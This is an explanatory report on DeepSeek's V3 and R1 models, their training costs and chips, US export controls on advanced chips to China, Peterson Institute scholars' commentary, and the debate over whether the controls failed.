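# The Peterson Institute on DeepSeek and whether chip export controls work

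## What did DeepSeek do, and which chip rules applied to it?

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company founded in 2023, became famous in January 2025 for AI models close to the best American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. DeepSeek's success started a debate in Washington over whether those controls had failed, and scholars at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a Washington economics think tank, joined it. Much of the debate depends on which chips DeepSeek had, when it got them, and what its widely quoted training cost of under 6 million dollars covers.

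### Why AI developers need so many chips

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the cost figure, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip would have needed about 318 years at the pace DeepSeek achieved. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of AI chips, most often Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). These chips have to keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between them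 matters too.

Inference, which is running the finished model for users, needs chips for as long as the service operates. Each response takes little computing power, or compute, but a popular service produces an enormous number of responses. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Gregory Allen notes that OpenAI was then serving 400 million people a week. As soon as DeepSeek became popular, it suffered outages and had to stop taking new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it far more likely that DeepSeek was short of compute, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

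### The controls, October 2022 to December 2024

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced the first broad limits on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons. BIS said China was using such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions, as well as to watch its own citizens.

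The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by lawyers at Covington, gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and the newer H100, reached both limits.

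Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that passed one half of the test, but it needed very little time. As CSIS explains, Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links, left the processing power alone, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, took light re-engineering. Both chips were legal. Their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

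Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government understood the mistake by December 2022. The government corrected it on 17 October 2023, and Chinese firms bought large numbers of these chips in the meantime. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China over roughly that year, although that includes products with little use in AI.

BIS announced the revision in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and dropped link speed from the test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if its total processing performance (a score that combines operations per second with the length of the numbers involved) reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The density condition was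 meant to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by buying more of them, without restricting old or gaming hardware. The H800 had kept its processing power, so it clearly exceeded the new limit. BIS also extended the licence requirement to firms with headquarters in China wherever they operated, though Chinese firms could still rent foreign chips through the cloud.

Nvidia responded in November 2023 with the H20, another cut-down version of the H100. It has fewer working cores but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. It stayed on sale the whole time DeepSeek was building its famous models.

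The last additions before those models appeared came on 2 December 2024. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS put controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which US exports need a licence. These measures aimed mostly at China's ability to make its own chips, and they came too late to affect a model that DeepSeek released the same month. (The AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world by country group, followed on 15 January 2025.)

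| Nvidia chip | What it is | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Best AI chip on the market in mid-2022 | Until the 2022 controls |
| H100 | Its successor | Never |
| A800, H800 | A100 and H100 with slower links | Until the October 2023 revision |
| H20 | H100 with less processing power and fast memory | From late 2023 until spring 2025 |

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

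DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade and that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. Funds of this kind run their own data centres and work hard to make them fast, which partly explains DeepSeek's strengths.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It beat GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, on several standard tests. According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, training V3 took less than a tenth of the chip time Llama needed. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips and described its methods at length in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

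The biggest reduction in computation comes from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a small routing network picks the few blocks of the model that seem most useful. V3 therefore needs about one eighteenth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would need.

DeepSeek's second method saves memory by compressing the intermediate results a model stores while generating text. The model keeps these results for all the text so far, so with long texts they can fill a chip's memory. TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost-cutting methods for V3 large model training in new paper* (2025) reports that the compressed results take up 70 kilobytes per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models use. This helps inference most, because one chip can then serve more users.

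DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take up less memory and the chip processes them faster, but they cause rounding errors that engineers have to keep in check. A scheduling method called DualPipe keeps the chips calculating while data moves between them, which helps a lot because slow links are the chip's one deliberate handicap. Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which can speed up its answers after training.

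R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they made it from V3 by reinforcement learning, that is, by letting the model try problems and rewarding success. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules scored them, for instance by checking the final number in a mathematics problem, and the training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

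advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves memory and compute.

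DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with these rewards alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the team added rounds of training on worked examples to produce R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It was slightly behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and far behind on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). The o1 numbers are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from China. Some commentators at first suspected DeepSeek of making up its results, but researchers at US universities soon reproduced part of them.

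### The 5.576 million dollars

The famous cost figure belongs to V3, and it is one multiplication:

2,788,000 H800 hours × 2 dollars an hour = 5,576,000 dollars

Spread over 2,048 chips, the hours come to a little under 57 days. The 2 dollars is an assumed rental price, so the product is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the training run, not a record of what DeepSeek spent.

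DeepSeek itself said that its figure for V3's final training run excludes earlier research and experiments, and a run like this one depends on hundreds of experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the cost of serving users. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom CSIS quotes, called counting only the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost", though he thought it a good measure of how efficient the training was. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of V3's full cost from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range that is wide mostly because outsiders know so little.

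The 294,000 dollars in that headline is a separate figure that DeepSeek published in September 2025 for the cost of turning V3 into R1. It applies the same assumed hourly price to 147,000 H800 hours, of which R1-Zero took 101,000. Together, the V3 and R1 figures come to about 5.87 million dollars. Like the V3 figure, the R1 figure leaves out preparatory work, including experiments that Guo and colleagues ran on a smaller model using A100s.

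Other companies' work may be another missing item. OpenAI said on 29 January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models would sometimes introduce themselves as ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but deny adding them on purpose. The ChatGPT introductions are weaker evidence than they seem, because stray web text alone could explain them.

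### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The 2,048 H800s are the chips in one training run. What DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned between them is much less certain.

High-Flyer's earliest chip purchases are the best documented. It had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had that many, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by CSIS. It bought them before the controls existed. The H800s in the published runs also look legal, since Nvidia has confirmed that it delivered the chips for R1 before the restrictions took effect.

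The size of DeepSeek's total chip stock is disputed. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. Many people took this to mean 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* instead listed about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order, all shared with High-Flyer. CSIS puts the number of H20s at 30,000. On this estimate, most of the stock consisted of chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China, and some of it may not have arrived yet. SemiAnalysis also put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the V3 figure, but the $1.6 billion is the price of machines that two companies use for years, while the V3 figure is the notional rent on a small share of them for 57 days.

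The 10,000 H100s are the chips that matter legally, because no one could ever lawfully sell them to China. SemiAnalysis based that figure on anonymous industry sources. Some Chinese media also reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, which the company would have had strong reason to hide. But the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's engineering choices only make sense if the links between chips are slow. That is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company's data centres, and DeepSeek has never published an inventory.

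### The market fall of 27 January 2025

The stock market reacted about a month after DeepSeek published V3 and its cost figure, and a week after it released R1. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day investors sold technology shares heavily, and Nvidia lost more than 600 billion dollars of market value by CSIS's count. Investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of the leading AI companies, including Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. If a good model needed only 2,048 second-rate chips, the world might need fewer of the best ones. Meanwhile, customers who wanted to run DeepSeek's models were pushing up the price of renting H100s on Amazon's cloud. Within weeks Nvidia's shares had recovered most of the loss.

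## What have Peterson Institute scholars said about DeepSeek and chip controls?

Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow, is PIIE's main commentator on chip controls and has written about them since their first year. His remarks in December 2026 imply that Chinese AI companies still depend on American chips, nearly two years after DeepSeek made many people doubt that they did. Searches found no PIIE text about DeepSeek from early 2025, but they did not cover the institute's own website, so its scholars may well have published one.

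PIIE describes itself as a research institution devoted to international economic policy. Martin Chorzempa has been there since 2017, and before that he worked on China's financial reforms at Peking University and for a think tank in Beijing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Martin Chorzempa*, a speaker biography, lists export controls, foreign investment screening and financial technology among his subjects. His colleague Chad Bown approaches chips from a background in trade policy. Bown hosts the podcast *Trade Talks* and was once chief economist at the State Department, according to the Hoover Institution.

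### Before DeepSeek

Bown was writing about chips and the US-China trade war by about 2020, before the first broad controls. He called the American semiconductor industry a "reluctant participant" in that conflict. In the 1980s, by contrast, American chipmakers pressed the US government to act against Japanese competitors.

Chorzempa (2023), in *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, argued that the October 2022 controls were causing both collateral damage and new opportunities elsewhere in the supply chain. His main case was South Korea, which the controls did not target. They did not affect most of the chip sales Korean companies made to China, but these companies made around 40 percent of their memory chips in factories there. The factories needed foreign machines, and foreign engineers to service them, and the United States was now restricting both. A rule meant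 to hold back Chinese chipmakers could therefore also hold back Korean companies that manufactured in China. Chorzempa concluded that firms and governments now had to weigh the risk of depending on the United States as well as the risk of depending on China.

The finding about sales has aged. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, and South Korean companies are the leading makers of it.

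In October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election, Chorzempa told a PIIE event that the United States would probably use more sanctions and export controls whoever won. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024) reports that he thought Donald Trump more likely to take drastic steps that would speed up the separation of the US and Chinese economies. Those steps could include expanding the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS control goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, and putting blocking sanctions on large Chinese companies such as Huawei. Blocking sanctions go much further than the Entity List because they freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

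The general forecast soon came true, though the Biden administration acted before Trump did. Its package of 2 December 2024 included two new foreign direct product rules, and its AI diffusion rule followed in January. Trump's record was less consistent. In spring 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, but in May it rescinded the diffusion rule.

### Chorzempa in December 2026

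PIIE scholar Chorzempa discussed export controls and the differences between AI models in *The US-China AI race*, a PIIE podcast episode from November 2025. In *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China* (2026), PIIE scholar Bown interviewed Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy programme, about subsidies, tariffs and export controls.

Chorzempa's most recent comments come from an interview published on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*, he said scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely, both at the White House and in Congress. He added that the Commerce Department was also under pressure over how well it enforces existing rules and stops networks that divert chips.

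Chorzempa also said that the department had just closed a loophole. The 2023 rules still let Chinese companies rent chips, so a Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre if the chips' owner was not Chinese. He was probably referring to the new regulation on remote access to computing power that Kurland (2026) discussed in November in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

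Chorzempa said the change could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term. He argued that Beijing wants its own AI technology, but Chinese firms need advanced chips both to develop it and to spread it through the economy. If DeepSeek's methods had made those chips unnecessary, losing access to them in Malaysia would do little harm. His argument therefore fits better with the view that the controls still constrain China than with the view that they have failed. But he was predicting the effect of a new rule, and EconoTimes does not report him mentioning DeepSeek or recommending further restrictions.

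In 2023 he was mostly concerned with how the controls hurt third countries, and in 2026 with how they affect China. The two concerns are largely compatible. The Malaysian case resembles the Korean one because the data-centre owners who lose Chinese customers are not Chinese. The longer-run effect on China is harder to predict, because companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. EconoTimes leaves open how far this will help China build its own chip industry.

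## Did DeepSeek's efficiency show that chip controls had failed?

In January 2025, many commentators thought DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers could do without large numbers of advanced chips. Defenders of the export controls replied within weeks. Both sides' claims can now be partly tested against what happened in 2025 and 2026.

### The case that the controls failed

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. He reasoned that American engineers who can always get more chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they would never have the best chips in large numbers, so they looked for ways to train with fewer. V3's design gives his argument some support, because methods such as DualPipe make up for the H800's slow links.

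Villasenor thought the problem would grow, because once China can make leading-edge chips itself, it will have plenty of compute as well as software that needs less of it. Meanwhile, American companies lose sales abroad. He also pointed to two older weaknesses, a busy black market in controlled chips and remote access to chips in other countries. He wanted the United States to outcompete China through investment at home and AI rules that favour innovation, instead of trying to hold it back.

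His argument assumed that DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate. The famous figure leaves out most of what the company spent, but the argument can still hold, because it depends only on DeepSeek having trained a model close to the best American ones on a modest number of second-rate chips, which it did with V3.

### The case that the controls still bind

The H800 chips that trained V3 reached China legally. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim emphasize this in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argue that if the government had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Controls also take time to work, because companies keep using the chips they already own. V3 is therefore evidence about a rule that the United States had replaced more than a year earlier. That is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek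 proved controls useless, but it doesn't show that the stricter rule works.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls hurt. According to CSIS, he told an interviewer in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. The bans did not stop DeepSeek from releasing V3 five months later, but his remarks suggest that it might have built something better with more chips.

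In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the controls in late January 2025 but disagreed with Liang on this point. He thought DeepSeek didn't have far fewer resources than American companies, since its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the largest of them had. If he was right, scarcity can't explain DeepSeek's efficiency, but DeepSeek's experience is also poor evidence that the controls were working.

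Defenders of the controls attributed the efficiency to a steady fall in the cost of AI. RAND estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has halved every eight months over the long run, which amounts to a 262,000-fold reduction over 12 years. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be about as good as the best American models of a year earlier would have been with half the training compute. On the normal trend, V3 should then have cost about an eighth as much as those models, with a factor of four from the year's progress and a factor of two from its lower quality.

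Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and his figures are hard to check. He says only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At 30 million dollars, it would have cost a little over five times V3's published figure, and at 50 million, nine times. Both ratios are near his trend and far below the gap implied by the popular idea that DeepSeek had done for 6 million dollars what cost its rivals billions.

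RAND adds that if having less compute led to better research, small start-ups would lead the field. This goes too far, because scarcity could push engineers towards efficiency without giving them the best model overall, and Villasenor's argument depends only on efficiency. CSIS makes the stronger objection that High-Flyer was already obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, and that American companies were pursuing it too. At most, the controls changed which kinds of efficiency Chinese engineers worked on.

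Chips also remain valuable as AI becomes more efficient. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them on far more chips. Experiments need chips too, and RAND compares them to a chemist trying many mixtures and discarding most of them. Reasoning models such as R1 use more computing power for inference.

On lost sales, CSIS replies that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. The reply is convincing as long as the shortage lasts, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China goes to another customer, usually an American one.

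### An illustrative example

As a made-up example, suppose one side has 100,000 chips and the other has 10,000 of the same kind. Both then find methods that get four times as much out of each chip.

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Equivalent in chips at the old efficiency | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10 to 1 |

The ratio of chips between the two sides has not changed, but the side with fewer chips can now build a model that used to take 40,000 chips. The controls have failed if they were meant to keep that side from building such a model, but they have worked if they were meant to keep the other side ahead.

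Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek comes from the difference between these two aims. Villasenor treats a near-frontier Chinese model as evidence against the controls, which makes sense if they were meant to keep such models from China. The reasons BIS gave in 2022 fit that aim fairly well, because a model good enough to help design a weapon is dangerous even if someone else has a better one. Amodei cares about the lead. He accepts that China will get tens of thousands of chips but wants to deny it the millions he thinks are needed to build AI smarter than nearly all humans. RAND likewise describes controls as a growing constraint, not an absolute barrier.

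The example can also turn a lead in chips into a lead in time:

time to catch up = ln(chip ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a side with a tenth of its rival's chips reaches the rival's starting point after ln 10 ÷ ln 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months, even if it never gets another chip. If both sides also expand their computing resources 4.6 times a year, an estimate of the industry's pace that CSIS cites, effective compute grows 18.4-fold a year and the smaller side stays only nine or ten months behind.

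Efficiency gains are rarely equal. If the smaller side improved eightfold and the larger side fourfold, a ten-to-one ratio would fall to five to one. But American companies can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own methods secret, which would push the ratio back up. The comparison also depends on chip quality, since with the penalty Liang described, 10,000 restricted chips would do the work of only 2,500 to 5,000 good ones.

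Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a huge lead in chips can look small in test results. The lead nearly disappears when a training method is new. In January 2025, a developer could make large gains in reasoning by spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and expected it to pass as companies spent more.

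### The gap between Chinese and American models

The ten-to-one ratio is fairly realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five Chinese models from 2025, by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, each took between 3.6 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its rougher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 14 to 18 times as many.

Results were much closer than that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, took over 100 times as many operations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok scored only 147.4 on Epoch's capability index to Kimi's 145.1. Kimi came out four months later and the Grok estimate is speculative, but the difference in operations would still be large even if the estimate were far off. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

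DeepSeek's later models fit this pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). The tests DeepSeek chose had made the lag look more like two months. V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The private result is more informative because DeepSeek could not have prepared for that test. V4 still cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

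Gaps given as percentages are harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates as 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, was reporting about 3%. The Stanford and Bloomberg figures for spring 2026 can't both describe the same thing, so the choice of tests evidently matters a lot, but Bloomberg's own series did fall quickly.

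The best evidence for the view that chip controls had failed came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports.

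K3 did much worse at hacking. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and CAISI, reports that K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The British and American institutes also tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to use one to take full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for about 20. These tests were preliminary and covered a single field. Still, K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and that success will matter more than the average to anyone worried about models reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability.

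The Decoder reports that the British institute had earlier put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. So the gap has shrunk, but it has not closed on the harder tests. Chips could still matter a lot with a lag this short, since in the worked example a ten-to-one advantage puts one fast-growing side only nine or ten months ahead of the other. It is less clear how much of the remaining lead is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more.

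### Other explanations for the narrow gap

Efficiency was probably not the only thing that kept Chinese models close to American ones. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models since 2024. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the accusation and China's reply that it was "groundless". In the same article, Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says Chinese developers cut the work involved in attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about tenfold because they could not simply add chips.

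Both accounts may be partly true. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. Distillation weakens the claim that frontier models no longer need many chips, because a company that distills another's model benefits from the compute used to build it.

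Smuggling grew after the rules tightened. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Until then, the legal chips were good enough to make it pointless. In mid-2024 journalists interviewed people from eight networks smuggling H100s, and there was evidence that each network had made deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find nothing missing.

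The eight networks' deals total at least $800 million. At about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's figures, that would have bought roughly 40,000 chips, or fewer at black-market prices. That would be plenty for one developer, but far fewer than the millions Amodei worries about. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The deals are consistent with that, but they all date from 2024 or earlier.

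China's own chips were a weak substitute in early 2025. RAND reported that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the first Ascend 910, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also obtained hundreds of thousands of chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of the controls. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries, and that he was leading a network of companies aiming to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. These sources do not include figures for Huawei's output in late 2026.

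Chinese developers' behaviour provides more recent evidence. Moonshot, the maker of K3, normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Huawei could readily supply the missing compute, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay. The strongest evidence that the controls failed therefore comes from a company that apparently relies on foreign chips, consistent with Villasenor's point about remote access. The New York Times also reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

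The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but if it fell because Chinese customers left, a 7% drop suggests that other buyers want most of those chips, as CSIS argued.

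Z.AI is already late with its next large model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One of the sources partly blames American companies' better defences against distillation, and says the new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

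## How did the DeepSeek argument enter US decisions on chip exports?

Members of Congress cited DeepSeek within days of R1's release, mostly to argue for tighter controls. In April 2025 the government restricted the chip that worried them most, but changed course three months later. Officials' stated reasons for their decisions usually had little to do with DeepSeek. The biggest chip rule under debate when R1 appeared was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had announced a week earlier.

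### The AI diffusion rule

The diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 extended export controls to the whole world, where earlier controls had mostly concerned China and a few dozen other countries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was for other countries to build their AI on American technology without letting adversaries misuse it.

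The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Everyone else fell into a middle group, which Barath Harithas describes in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It included India, Israel, Poland and Singapore as well as Yemen. The rule measured their purchases in H100 equivalents:

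| Buyer | Limit in the middle group |
|---|---|
| Any company placing a small order | About 1,700 chips without a licence, not counted towards the country's cap |
| A whole country | About 50,000 chips through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A trusted company from the middle group | 100,000 chips by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
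| A trusted company from the US or a close ally | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

These limits would have tightened as chips improved. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s.

To become trusted, a company had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as staff vetting, computer security, and reporting where it installed chips. Companies from the middle group also had to show that they were cutting Chinese suppliers out of their supply chains. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined.

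The rule also controlled model weights, a model's trained parameters. Anyone who obtains the weights can run a model without having the chips that trained it, so limiting chips alone would leave a gap. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models.

### What DeepSeek's release meant for the rule

DeepSeek's figures made the exemption for small chip orders look generous. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, so a company could have bought 1,700 H100s without a licence and trained the model in about 68 days. The training would also have used only about a thirtieth of the computation needed to trigger the controls on model weights.

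The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) pointed out that a buyer could get around the exemption's limit by setting up several shell companies. It proposed lowering the limit to about 300 chips, with which training V3 would take more than a year. But the rule's designers were mainly worried about much larger data centres, because they expected the big breakthroughs to come from scale. If they were right, limiting those data centres mattered more than preventing a cheap model like V3.

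On one reading, DeepSeek's success made the caps more important, because they closed a route for chips to reach China. Harithas wrote that China was still short of compute for running and deploying models, and that fewer spare chips in third countries would leave fewer for China to obtain. Malaysia was the main example, and CSIS cites projections that its data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, leasing 628 of those megawatts. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, so Malaysia's basic allowance of 50,000 H100s would have used only about 70 megawatts.

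Harithas also worried that the caps would push countries towards Chinese models. A government that could not buy enough chips to train its own model could build on DeepSeek's free models, and the rule's exemption for open weights gave developers another reason to prefer open models. He thought resentment would push countries further in that direction, since the rule was meant to keep those in the middle group a generation behind.

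These two readings are compatible, because caps could keep chips from China while making Chinese software more popular elsewhere. The second effect was limited, because countries that adopt a free model still need chips to run it, and in early 2025 China had few good ones to spare. Neither reading was tested, because the caps never came into force.

### DeepSeek in Congress

The House Select Committee on China sent its *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) on 29 January, nine days after R1's release. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider restricting the H20. They also wanted tighter controls on shipments through countries where buyers might divert chips to China.

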